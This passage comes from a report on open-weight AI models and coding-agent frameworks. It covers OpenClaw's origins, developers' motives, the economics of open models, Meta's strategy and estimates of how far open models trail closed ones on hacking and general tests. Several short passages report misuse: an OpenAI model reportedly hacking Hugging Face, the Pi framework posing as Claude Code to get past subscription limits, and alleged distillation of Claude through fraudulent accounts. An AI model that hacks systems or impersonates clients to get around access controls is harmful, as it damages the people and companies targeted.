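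| OpenHands | OpenHands, formerly All Hands AI | Open | Many developers' |
| mini-SWE-agent | Researchers at Princeton and Stanford | Open | Many developers' |
| Aider | Paul Gauthier and volunteers | Open | Many developers' |
| Pi | Mario Zechner's earendil-works | Open | Many developers' |
| OpenCode | Anomaly | Open | Many developers' |
| Hermes | Nous Research | Open | Many developers' |
| OpenClaw | OpenClaw Foundation | Open | Many developers' |

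The Chinese companies that publish open-weight models also publish agent frameworks. Alibaba has Qwen Code, Moonshot AI has Kimi CLI and ByteDance has Trae Agent. Qwen Code began as a copy of Gemini CLI, which Google had released under the Apache 2.0 licence. In May 2026 Google announced a closed successor to Gemini CLI. As with weights, Google can keep future versions private but can't withdraw the code that Alibaba and others already have.

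Company backing does not guarantee popularity. On GitHub, the main site for publishing code, users can "star" a project to bookmark it or show approval. By 10 July 2026, Hermes had about 212,000 stars and OpenCode 184,000, compared with 105,000 for Gemini CLI and 29,000 for goose.

University researchers have mostly built coding agents to study how they work. SWE-agent, which began at Princeton, gave models specially designed commands for viewing and editing files, and showed that the design of those commands affects performance. Its successor, mini-SWE-agent, gives the model only a command line. Its developers report that it solves over 74 per cent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs. OpenHands, a much more elaborate framework that academic researchers helped to start and a company now runs, reports 77.6 per cent. The two teams tested with different models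 at different times, so the scores don't reliably show which framework is better, but they do show that a very small one can be useful.

Individual programmers started Aider, Pi and AutoGPT. AutoGPT gave many people their first look at an autonomous agent in April 2023, and O'Reilly, the technical publisher, compares that moment to the arrival of OpenClaw. Projects like these can depend heavily on their founders. Aider had its last stable release in February 2026, and most new development has moved to a copy that volunteers maintain.

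### How OpenClaw began and changed hands

Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer who had spent 13 years building a software company, started OpenClaw in November 2025. He wanted to text an assistant from his phone and have it carry out tasks on his computer. The first prototype took an hour to build and just connected WhatsApp to Claude Code, according to *Рік лобстера або як OpenClaw змінює майбутнє вже зараз*, a Ukrainian profile of him in Компьютерное Обозрение.

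Steinberger called the project Clawd, a pun on Claude, until Anthropic's lawyers asked him to reconsider the name. He renamed it Moltbot and then, in late January 2026, OpenClaw. He announced the OpenClaw name on the project's website, where he wrote that the project had drawn two million visitors in a week and that he could no longer maintain it alone. Meanwhile, researchers had begun to find serious security problems in the software.

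Independent records confirm how quickly it grew on GitHub. Ecosyste.ms, which catalogues open-source projects, dates the repository to 24 November 2025 and counted 117,532 stars on 30 January 2026. By 15 February it had 196,000 stars and 600 contributors, according to Willison (2026), a programmer and blogger.

The number of users is much less certain, since people can star a project without running it. The OpenClaw Foundation claims that "4.5 million new claws" appear every week but doesn't define a claw. If each one were a new user, OpenClaw would gain over 200 million users a year, so claws are probably something else, such as installations or short-lived agents.

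In mid-February Steinberger joined OpenAI. The company's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that OpenClaw would "live in a foundation" as an open-source project with OpenAI's continued support (Mijares Torres, 2026, *OpenAI hires OpenClaw AI agent developer Peter Steinberg*). Steinberger said in his announcement that OpenAI already sponsored the project. OpenAI therefore hired OpenClaw's creator without taking ownership of the software.

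By August 2026 the foundation was a registered American non-profit with ten full-time staff. Its largest donor is the University of Michigan. Tencent and the software company Red Hat assign employees to the project, and Nvidia and Microsoft have built products on it. OpenAI, also a major donor, supplies access to its models and has an internal team, led by Steinberger, that works on improving OpenClaw.

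The foundation calls itself neutral ground, "the Switzerland of AI", but says that Steinberger still makes the decisions, "especially the technical ones". So the person with the most control over OpenClaw works for one of the companies it is meant to be neutral between. This matters less because the software's MIT licence lets anyone unhappy with his decisions copy the code and develop it separately. The project has continued to change quickly. A second major version, released around the start of September, changed installation, memory, security and collaboration, according to InfoQ's *OpenClaw 2.0 Releases with Simplified Setup and Collaborative Agents* (2026).

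### Why one programmer can reach so many people

Steinberger needed only a computer and access to somebody else's model to build OpenClaw, whereas training a model like gpt-oss-120b takes thousands of specialised chips. Coding agents did much of the programming for him. The United Nations University says he built OpenClaw "essentially solo with AI agents", which describes the first weeks better than the later project, which had hundreds of contributors.

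A framework is also cheap to run. The ZeroClaw project, a rival to OpenClaw, advertises that its framework runs on $10 hardware with less than 5 MB of memory. These figures exclude the model, which can run on a hosting company's machines.

Most frameworks let the user choose the model. OpenClaw connects to closed models such as Claude, GPT and Gemini (Help Net Security, *OpenClaw creator Peter Steinberger joins OpenAI*, 2026). Its January release added support for two open-weight models, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash. Outlook Business' *Peter Steinberger* reports that users in China have paired OpenClaw with DeepSeek.

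The choice of model affects privacy more than OpenClaw's advertising suggests. A user who connects OpenClaw to Claude sends Anthropic every message and file that the model reads, even though the project promises "Your machine. Your rules." and contrasts itself with assistants that keep data on other people's servers. Users can keep all of this data on their own hardware only if they also run an open-weight model there.

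Models are not perfectly interchangeable. OpenCode gives OpenAI's models a different editing tool from the one it gives other models, and Hermes includes code to repair badly formatted tool requests, which its builders had noticed in open models. Developers of closed models can also try to restrict which frameworks may use a subscription, but they do not always succeed. For example, Pi can identify itself to Anthropic's servers as Claude Code, which lets a user run it on an ordinary Claude subscription.

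## Why do developers give their work away?

Developers publish models for commercial, political, scientific and personal reasons, and many have several. The reasons matter for safety because they affect what a developer stands to lose if a published model causes harm. Companies' own explanations call for some caution, because companies have an incentive to emphasize public benefit over commercial aims such as selling more chips.

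### What developers said in interviews

Linåker and colleagues interviewed 17 developers from 14 open language model projects, usually for 30 to 60 minutes each. They found six of the developers through a list of 250 heavily downloaded models on Hugging Face. The list lacked community projects, so they chose the other eleven from their own knowledge of the field.

The projects ranged from Meta's Llama to Masakhane, a grassroots network that works on African languages. Others came from Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company; SCB 10X, the innovation arm of a Thai bank; Cohere for AI, the non-profit arm of the start-up Cohere; the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI); and OpenGPT-X, a German consortium led by the research organisation Fraunhofer. The researchers sorted the motives into three groups.

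| Group | Motive | Projects |
|---|---|---|
| Social | Wider access to AI | AI Singapore, BigScience, Cohere for AI |
| Social | Better models for neglected languages | AI Singapore, Cohere for AI, Masakhane, OpenGPT-X, SCB 10X, SpeakLeash |
| Social | Teaching and sharing skills | BigScience, EleutherAI, Masakhane |
| Social | A duty to release publicly funded work | National Library of Norway, OpenGPT-X |
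| Economic | Pooling effort to compete with larger companies | AI Singapore, OpenGPT-X, SCB 10X |
| Economic | Recognition and recruitment | Ant Group, BAAI, BigScience, SCB 10X |
| Economic | Getting a company's models into more products | Meta |
| Technological | Rebuilding closed models in the open | Ant Group, BigScience, EleutherAI, Hugging Face, OpenGPT-X |
| Technological | Shared tools and tests | BAAI, EleutherAI, Hugging Face |
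| Technological | Showing that small models can compete | Hugging Face |

Developers were often both idealistic and ambitious. BigScience recruited volunteers from around the world to promote inclusion, but the project's interviewee also said that open-source groups release models to gain recognition and to "shape the narrative" about who does the best work.

The study is more informative about public and volunteer projects than about large companies, since nobody from Alibaba, DeepSeek, Google, Mistral, Nvidia or OpenAI took part. The researchers acknowledge that they chose successful, well-known projects and that interviewees may have described themselves flatteringly. One of the four researchers works for Hugging Face, whose own project was in the sample.

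The interviews help explain why so many developers publish weights without the training data. Some organisations treat their training methods as trade secrets, and many are reluctant to share datasets that cost a lot to prepare. A company can release a model's weights and still keep the data and methods it needs to build the next one.

### Selling what goes with the model

A free model can pay for itself if it leads people to buy something else from the same company. Nvidia sells the chips that run models, so it benefits when more people run them. Luong notes that Nvidia designed Nemotron 3, an open-weight model from March 2026, to run on its own hardware.

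As a hypothetical example, suppose 1,000 businesses each have $100,000 to spend on an AI project. With a closed model, each pays $60,000 to the model's owner and $40,000 for chips. If an equally good model is free, each might spend $70,000 on chips and save the rest, which raises total chip sales by $30 million. A chip maker with 80 per cent of the market gets $24 million of that, and if half its revenue is profit, it earns an extra $12 million. If it spent $10 million developing the free model, it comes out $2 million ahead.

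A chip maker with 10 per cent of the market would lose $8.5 million on the same release. It would get $3 million in extra sales and $1.5 million in profit on them, while its competitors took most of the benefit. To make money, it would need a model that was cheaper to produce or that gave customers a reason to prefer its chips. This may be why chip makers publish so many adapted versions of other companies' models, which cost much less to produce than new ones.

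The size of the effect is unknown. Luong gives no estimate of how many extra chips Nemotron has sold, and some customers would have bought them anyway. The same reasoning applies to Alibaba, which sells cloud computing, but the connection is weaker because customers can run Qwen on a competitor's servers. Luong documents Qwen's reach in detail but gives no figure for how much it adds to Alibaba's cloud sales.

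Other companies can also profit from a free model. When Meta released the weights of its large model Muse Spark Open on 15 October 2026, customers could immediately rent it from hosting companies such as Together AI and Groq, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). Meta also optimised it to run on a pair of Apple's Mac Studio computers. Apple benefits if people buy those computers to run the model, even if Meta earns nothing. Meta seems to want its models used widely. Its interviewee in Linåker and colleagues' study described promoting Llama on other companies' devices, from augmented reality glasses to medical equipment.

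### Users, improvements and staff

A little-known company may find it hard to sell access to a model, especially abroad. Businesses may not want to send confidential data to a Chinese company's servers, for example, but they can download its model and run it on their own. Luong reports that some businesses probably avoid Chinese models for political and security reasons, yet Airbnb uses Qwen for customer service because it is cheap and performs well. Chinese developers also give up less income by publishing their models, since consumers in China are less willing to pay for software.

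Besides their price, open-weight models appeal to customers who need a model whose developer cannot refuse their work. Business Standard's *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* reports that Hugging Face used a Chinese open-weight model to defend itself in July 2026, after an OpenAI model hacked it, because closed models restrict cybersecurity work.

Popularity can then bring in investors. Luong cites Moonshot AI and MiniMax, which used widely downloaded models to attract capital, customers and engineers. MiniMax raised $619 million when it listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, and its share price doubled on the first day. Luong takes this as a sign of confidence in open models, but MiniMax also makes the popular Hailuo video generators, and we can't tell from the share price which products investors valued.

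Outsiders sometimes improve a published model, or find out how to improve the next one. An Ai2 developer told Linåker and colleagues about research on "glitch tokens", pieces of text that make a model fail in strange but repeatable ways. The researchers suspected that these tokens had appeared too rarely in training, which is much easier to check when the training data are public, as Ai2's are. Their findings led Ai2 to work that improved its models. A company that publishes only weights is likely to get less help of this kind.

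Such a company can still learn from derivatives. ByteDance fine-tuned one of Alibaba's Qwen models to describe videos, and Luong found that the result was the most downloaded model on Hugging Face in late 2025. Alibaba got a free demonstration of what its model could do, but its competitors, including ByteDance, could learn from it just as easily.

Outsiders contribute less to training, which is the central work. EleutherAI's interviewee said few people outside the group contribute to its training software, because the work takes specialist knowledge. Outsiders more often help by collecting data, writing tests and reporting faults.

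Openness also helps with hiring. Engineers who work on a published model can show other people what they have made, which engineers at secretive companies often can't do. BAAI's interviewee said that the organization's open-source strategy helps it recruit talented people who might otherwise go into industry. An SCB 10X developer made a similar point about companies, saying that nobody will know how good a model is if it stays internal. These accounts are plausible, but the study doesn't measure how many recruits openness brings.

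### China's industrial policy

The Chinese government has supported open-source software since the early 2000s, when it funded Red Flag Linux as a replacement for Microsoft Windows. Its 2017 plan for AI encouraged open-source platforms, and its AI+ Initiative of August 2025 called for adopting AI throughout the economy. Luong explains that open models suit a country with limited access to advanced chips, because companies can adapt existing models cheaply and depend less on foreign suppliers.

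China's national and local governments subsidise both the companies that run models and the people who use them. Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia have offered to cut cloud providers' electricity bills by up to half, and local governments in Beijing, Guangdong and Hangzhou have invested millions in open-source AI. The national government helps pay for access to models that are already cheap. These incentives have not always created demand. Data centres in the three regions with cheap electricity were running at only 20 to 30 per cent of capacity.

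Luong argues that this policy sets off two self-reinforcing "loops". In the digital loop, a laboratory publishes a model and other developers adapt and improve it, which gives the whole industry a better starting point for its next models. In the physical loop, factories and robotics companies use small adapted models, collect data from machines and cameras, and train better models on that data. Since small models need less powerful chips, American export controls do little to slow the physical loop.

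The evidence for the digital loop is stronger. Luong can point to derivatives such as ByteDance's video model, and to a count by the research group Epoch AI showing that Chinese open models rose from 32 in 2022 to 337 in 2025. State support is only one possible cause of the rise. DeepSeek's sudden fame in 2025 also persuaded competitors to publish their models. Luong leaves open whether Chinese companies prefer openness or have adapted to a shortage of chips.

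As an example of the physical loop, Luong describes a Guangdong factory that used camera data to improve its quality inspections. The factory reduced equipment repair rates by 20 per cent and saved more than one million yuan ($140,000) a year. But Luong does not say that the factory used an open model, or that its data improved anyone else's model. Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, wrote in 2025 that China's high-quality data were still "fragmented and scattered". The loop is a reasonable prediction, but the published examples do not show it working across an industry.

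### Public money for languages and independence

Governments and charities often fund open models because large companies neglect their languages. OpenGPT-X set out to cover all 24 official EU languages, and AI Singapore covers 13 Southeast Asian languages and dialects. Masakhane's interviewee told Linåker and colleagues that many African-language datasets already existed but that African universities would not pay for access. Masakhane therefore made its own dataset.

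Some public bodies also feel obliged to publish work that taxpayers paid for. The National Library of Norway releases everything it legally can. OpenGPT-X used 800,000 hours of publicly funded processor time to train its Teuken-7B model, and the person interviewed from the project said it was good to give something back.

National independence is a related aim. The same interviewee argued that Europe has no AI companies as large as DeepSeek, let alone the American ones, so smaller organisations there need to share their work. AI Singapore tries to publish foundations that are "70% complete" and lets others finish them for their own purposes. Public support can benefit companies too. The French government gave BigScience subsidised supercomputer time, and some participants later took BigScience's code and techniques to Mistral and Cohere.

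Many of these projects are only partly independent. SpeakLeash built its Polish models on Mistral's, while AI Singapore used both Google's Gemma, which handles Southeast Asian languages better, and Meta's Llama, which works with more software. Starting from an existing model saves a lot of money, but the base model's developer decides whether to publish the next version and on what terms. An Ant Group developer said he could not apply for Llama's licence because his identity documents showed that he was in mainland China.

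### What individuals gain

Publishing a model or dataset helps researchers' careers by making their work easier to use and cite. Students can gain skills and contacts. Masakhane teaches its volunteers to program, train models and write papers, and several have gone on to graduate degrees abroad. Others do the work because they enjoy it. The Ant Group interviewee guessed that half of China's open-source AI community are doctoral students who do little but sleep and work.

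A successful project can also lead to a job. Peter Steinberger joined OpenAI about three months after starting OpenClaw, though very few programmers can expect anything similar. Most programmers give up much less by sharing their work than a company does by publishing a model. Someone who has already compressed a model for their own computer loses almost nothing by uploading the file, so a little gratitude or reputation may be enough reason to share it.

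That explanation is partly guesswork, because Linåker and colleagues excluded hobby projects and did not study agent frameworks. Models that individuals and small accounts convert for others to use make up a large share of Hugging Face's downloads, but the motives of the people who convert them are poorly documented.

### Who gets paid when people use open models

Open models account for much more of the world's AI use than of its AI revenue. The Open Source Initiative cites an estimate from Mozilla, maker of the Firefox browser, that open models process 20 per cent of tokens but take only 4 per cent of revenue. The Linux Foundation's *Revealing the Hidden Economics of Open Models in the AI Era* reports matching figures for closed models, with about 80 per cent of usage and 96 per cent of revenue. Its data come from OpenRouter, where closed models cost six times as much on average as competing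 open ones.

The figures are consistent with one another. If customers buy 20 units of text from open models at $1 each and 80 units from closed models at $6 each, they spend $20 on open models and $480 on closed ones. Open models then account for 4 per cent of the $500 total.

However, in its own announcement, Mozilla gives open models roughly a third of usage and the same 4 per cent of revenue. Both figures could be true only if closed models cost about twelve times as much, so they probably describe different periods or datasets. NeuronFeed, in a summary of Mozilla's report, puts open models' share of OpenRouter tokens above half. The 20 per cent estimate is therefore probably out of date, and the revenue share may be too.

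Even a current figure would not show what developers earn, because OpenRouter's customers pay for running a model, and the company that runs an open model is often not the one that trained it. Someone who runs the weights at home pays neither company. The figure also leaves out Nvidia's extra chip sales. A low share of revenue therefore need not worry Nvidia, but a small developer with nothing else to sell may struggle to pay for its next model.

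Customers may also have good reasons to pay more for closed models, since part of the higher price covers work they would otherwise have to do themselves. *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle* (Shrivastava, 2026) reports Mozilla's finding that businesses still favour closed models because open ones are harder to deploy, support and govern.

Many companies therefore publish some models and charge for others. Google publishes Gemma and keeps its stronger Gemini models closed. A company can also charge some users of a published model. Mistral, for example, requires anyone who wants to offer Large 4 as a service to buy a separate licence. Meta's licence for Muse Spark Open has "limited commercial terms" that let many developers use the model for free, which implies that others must pay.

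### Why Meta closed its models and opened them again

Meta began to retreat from openness in April 2025, when it published two Llama 4 models but held back the largest, Behemoth. That July its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, cited safety as a reason to publish less, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful about what we choose to open-source'*. The Muse Spark models that followed, built by a team Meta had formed earlier that summer, were closed at first.

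Journalists and analysts have offered other reasons for Meta's decision to keep its best models closed. Business Standard says the poor reception of Llama 4 forced a change of strategy. The Nightly's *What you need to know from Mark Zuckerberg's 6500-word vision* says Meta wanted models it could keep to itself and charge people to use. According to Luong, Meta was also worried that DeepSeek and other Chinese laboratories had used Llama's architecture to catch up. All of these could be true, and each would lead to the same decision, so the decision reveals little about which mattered most.

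Zuckerberg changed direction again on 10 August 2026, when Meta published Muse Glimmer, a small open-weight model for computers with a single graphics card, and promised to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model. In an accompanying essay, he argued against concentrating control of AI in a few hands. There was also a commercial case. The Straits Times' *Meta launches new AI model as CEO Mark Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* reports that businesses were growing wary of rising AI bills and that Meta hoped to meet demand for models that run on people's own devices.

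When Meta released the larger model in October as Muse Spark Open, it already had a better one to sell. Arab 48's *ميتا تتيح "ميوز سبارك" للتنزيل والتشغيل المحلي* (2026) reports that Muse Wonder, Meta's strongest family of models, remains available only through the company's own services. A developer gives up less by releasing a model that a better one has replaced. Zuckerberg's argument about concentrated power is hard to reconcile with keeping Muse Wonder closed, although his earlier safety argument could justify it.

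### What each motive predicts about safety spending

A developer pays for safety tests and training before it knows whether anyone will use the model, and the work can delay a release. How much it spends should depend partly on what it hopes to gain.

A chip maker earns money from almost any use of its chips, including use by people who have removed a model's safeguards, so chip sales alone give it little reason to prevent tampering. But it has reason to make the model reliable for businesses that buy chips in bulk, and a large company also has a reputation to protect. Luong's discussion of Nemotron gives no figures for Nvidia's safety spending.

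Speed is especially valuable to a challenger because attention soon moves to the next release. Challengers are therefore likely to test quickly and focus on faults that would put off customers. A challenger that wants to sell to foreign banks or hospitals may spend more on testing, since published safety results could help to overcome distrust. Governments can also affect how much developers test. In September 2025 China's internet regulator released a framework for technical standards that emphasised the risks of open-source models. In August 2026, by contrast, the Trump administration told developers that it would not put open-weight models through its voluntary safety tests, according to two sources cited by The Straits Times.

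Developers who rely on outside help may expect other people to do some of the safety work. For instance, SpeakLeash volunteers gave more than 60,000 responses to surveys about toxic text. This help is valuable for a language that large companies have neglected, but volunteers are less likely to have the laboratories or security clearances needed to test whether a model can help someone build weapons.

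Publicly funded projects answer to taxpayers, which should make them more careful, but they can spend their grants only on agreed tasks. Linåker and colleagues list the OpenGPT-X consortium's tasks as infrastructure, data filtering, training and evaluation. Safety tests could come under evaluation, but safety has no task of its own. Individual programmers have reputations to protect but usually have no budget.

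A company will sometimes do extra safety work because it is publishing a model's weights. Meta gave Muse Spark Open, which it released in October, additional safety training for this reason, and says the model met its internal thresholds for release. It did not say how much the training cost, and it released the weights before the full evaluation report. Zuckerberg has also promised that Meta's independent board will be able to approve the safety criteria for future releases and review whether models meet them, Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reports.

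These predictions remain largely untested. Linåker and colleagues found it striking that safety was almost absent from their interviews, apart from concerns about copyright and data licences. Their questions covered collaboration, motives and governance, so the interviewees may have cared about safety without bringing it up. Testing the predictions would require data on safety budgets and staff numbers from developers with different motives, which neither Linåker and colleagues nor Luong provides.

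## How far do open models trail closed ones?

In most independent measurements from 2026, the strongest open-weight models trail the strongest closed ones by three to eight months, a delay called the capability lag. The lag matters for safety because once an open-weight model matches a closed model's dangerous ability, anyone can download the model and nobody can recall the copies.

### Calculating the lag

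The simplest method takes an open model's score on a test, finds the first closed model that scored at least as high, and compares release dates:

lag = D − T

An open model's lag can be measured as the time between the date a closed model first reached its score and the date the open model came out. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) applies this measure to the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several difficult tests. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, scored 51, a level GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier. The best closed model by then, Claude Fable 5, scored 60. The lag can therefore be short even when the difference in ability is large, if closed models are improving quickly.

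Closed models also improve in jumps, so the estimated lag can change by months depending on which closed model is used for comparison. On Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 scores 151.6, between GPT-5 (150.0) and Gemini 3 Pro (153.5). It came out eight months after GPT-5 and five months after Gemini 3 Pro.

### The British tests of hacking ability

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published its first estimate of how far open models trail closed ones in July 2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro.

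AISI gave the models 70 short tasks that tested skills such as finding software flaws and breaking cryptography. The easiest suit a technical person with little security experience, and the hardest usually need an expert with more than ten years of it. Each model had five attempts per task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex at every level of difficulty. Both closed models came out on 5 February 2026 and GLM-5.2 on 16 June, a lag of just over four months.

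AISI also had the models attack "The Last Ones", a simulated company network with about 20 computers. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten runs of up to 100 million tokens each, GLM-5.2 got about as far on average as Opus 4.5, which was released in November 2025. That puts the lag at just under seven months. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to follow a long plan. AISI treats these results as weaker evidence because it has only a few simulated networks.

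AISI's headline figure, a lag of four to seven months, fits GLM-5.2 better than DeepSeek V4-Pro. V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5 on the short tasks, a lag of five months. But on the simulated network it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had never been the best closed model for hacking, so V4-Pro's lag there was more than seven months.

The lag was longer in AISI's earlier tests, at six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. Those tests were internal, so outsiders cannot easily check how much of the change came from the models.

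The open models were also cheaper. On tasks that both models solved every time, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. On tasks that Opus 4.5 and V4-Pro likewise both solved every time, the costs were $12.50 and $0.28. AISI used the developers' advertised prices but ran the open models through other providers, so real costs may differ. The saving also depends on which models are compared. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compared V4-Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, a small closed model of similar ability, and found that V4-Pro ranged from 53 per cent cheaper to 41 per cent more expensive, depending on the test.

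### Estimates of general ability

Epoch AI measures the lag using an index that combines many tests. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open model available, found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better, and counted the days since. The lag averaged four months. Epoch AI had earlier found an average of three months for January 2023 to October 2025.

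This method favours open models. Epoch recalculates the scores many times from random samples of the test results, and counts an open model as having caught up if it beats the closed model in at least 5 per cent of these recalculations. If Epoch required the open model's actual score to be higher, the average lag would be six months. The average difference in score was eight points, about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. Six months therefore seems a better estimate of how long open models take to become equally capable.

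CAISI uses a statistical method designed for school exams. It treats models as students and estimates each one's ability, θ, and each task's difficulty, δ, from the pattern of successes and failures. The probability that a model solves a task is then:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI scores models' abilities on a scale where a model has an even chance at a task whose difficulty equals its ability. Each extra 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4-Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5 has about 14 times the odds of solving a given task. If V4-Pro solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93 per cent of the time.

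By this method, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) finds that the model matched GPT-5.2 in overall ability, six months after GPT-5.2's release. In hacking, it matched Opus 4.6, released four months before it. The hacking result agrees with AISI's result on short tasks. CAISI had earlier estimated that V4-Pro was about eight months behind overall.

### Why the estimates differ

The same two models can look anywhere from two to eight months behind, depending on the test.

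| Comparison | Lag of GLM-5.2 (months) | Lag of DeepSeek V4-Pro (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's own claims | About 2 (coding) | About 2 |
| AISI, short hacking tasks | 4 | 5 |
| AISI, simulated network | Just under 7 | More than 7 |
| CAISI, hacking | 4 | No estimate |
| CAISI, overall | 6 | 8 |

Developers choose which tests to report, and they can tune a model to public tests. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 at coding. But CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite programs in another programming language. GLM-5.2 scored 42 per cent on PortBench and GPT-5.5 scored 78 per cent, while on SWE-bench Verified, a public set of software bugs, they scored 75 and 81 per cent. PortBench may be harder, so tuning may not explain the whole difference. Epoch also says that open models tend to do worse on private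 tests, and that its own estimate of the lag may therefore be too short.

In his newsletter, Interconnects AI, Lambert predicts that open models will stay closest to closed ones in coding, because public code is plentiful and a computer can check whether a program works. The PortBench scores are a reason for caution, since they show a large gap in coding.

The estimated lag also depends on which models are compared. AISI compares open models with the closed models that are best at hacking, while CAISI bases its overall figure on a comparison with the leading American models across several subjects. Epoch can include only models with enough public test results. A closed developer may also keep a stronger model private, which would make the real lag longer than outsiders can measure.

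A larger computing budget lets a model work longer on a problem. CAISI allowed one million tokens for each PortBench task, counting input tokens at a reduced rate, while AISI allowed up to 100 million for an attack on its simulated network. Budget probably does not explain AISI's four-month figure. When AISI raised the limit to 50 million tokens per task on a larger set of short tasks, GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro still matched the same closed models.

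### Measurements since July 2026

Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, released in July, beat GLM-5.2 but remained well behind the best closed models. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 reached step 17 of "The Last Ones" on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The institutes also asked it to exploit 41 real flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. It never managed to run code of its own choosing, the most serious kind of success, while the best closed models did so for about 20. The institutes did not estimate K3's lag in months from these results.

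Later estimates show no clear trend. In September, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put open models about seven months behind at reasoning about photographs of half-assembled IKEA furniture. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 level with closed models from six to seven months earlier. That gap is no shorter than AISI's July estimate, though the tests differ. On 3 December, Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind and Amazon Ergo 177.

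Even if the lag stays the same, its practical importance can grow. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's R1 in early 2025, whereas GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that people pay Anthropic for.

### Why open models stay close

Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). The essay examines how companies with so much less computing power keep up.

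One way open developers can catch up is by copying closed developers' methods. Academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering, several competitors produced their own reasoning models within months. But closed developers can also learn from DeepSeek's papers. Copying takes time, too. Even a company that understood a rival's method immediately might need three months to train a new model.

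Developers who build on a shared base model avoid the expense of pre-training their own. DeepSeek, for example, used several Qwen models to make smaller versions of R1. On a mathematics competition, R1 scored 79.8 per cent, the 32-billion-parameter version 72.6 per cent, and the 1.5-billion-parameter version 28.9 per cent. Such sharing helps an ability spread once an open model has it, but explains less about how the leading open models catch up with closed ones.

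Developers can pass abilities from a closed model to an open one through distillation, which means training the open model on the closed model's answers. Epoch AI guesses that this could cut the computing power they need several-fold, but not tenfold. The evidence is patchy, and a distilled model may do well on particular tests without being as capable in general. Developers also still have to train their models by trial and error, which takes more computing power.

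### Anthropic's accusations

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude without permission. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) alleges that they used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

| Company | Alleged exchanges | Main abilities sought |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, avoiding censored topics |
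| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Using tools, coding, operating computers |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding, coordinating tools |

Anthropic says it identified the companies from internet addresses, account data and, in some cases, information from other businesses. It traced some accounts to particular DeepSeek researchers and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It caught MiniMax while the alleged campaign was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax allegedly redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

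None of the three companies appears to have published a detailed reply. In its post, Anthropic alleged breaches of its terms of service and regional restrictions, though Fortune (2026) described the alleged conduct as a violation of corporate law. Anthropic competes with these companies and used the accusations to argue for limits on chip exports. The post describes the evidence but omits the underlying logs, so readers cannot verify who was behind the accounts.

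It is also unclear how much the exchanges helped. Anthropic says the companies' progress depends "in significant part" on American models, but gives no measurement. The alleged DeepSeek traffic was less than 1 per cent of the total, so it is weak evidence that distilling Claude explains DeepSeek's success. The evidence is stronger for MiniMax, which Epoch estimates may have obtained 100 billion tokens, while about 4 billion were enough to distil R1.

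Distillation may also leave gaps in an open model's abilities. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a reason for Kimi K3's weakness at hacking. This may be because closed models refuse to write many exploits for ordinary customers, which leaves few examples to copy.

### How long defenders have

AISI describes the lag as preparation time. Defenders with access to the strongest closed models can use them to find and fix weaknesses before attackers can download a similar model without its safeguards. If the lag is four months and a software company needs one month to find a flaw and another to fix it, its customers have two months to install the fix.

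The time available varies with the attacker. Both institutes tested closed models with external safeguards switched off. The public versions have those safeguards on, so a criminal might find an older but less restricted open model more useful, even before open models catch up. People who can run only small models have to wait longer. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for a home graphics card matched the best closed models within a year.

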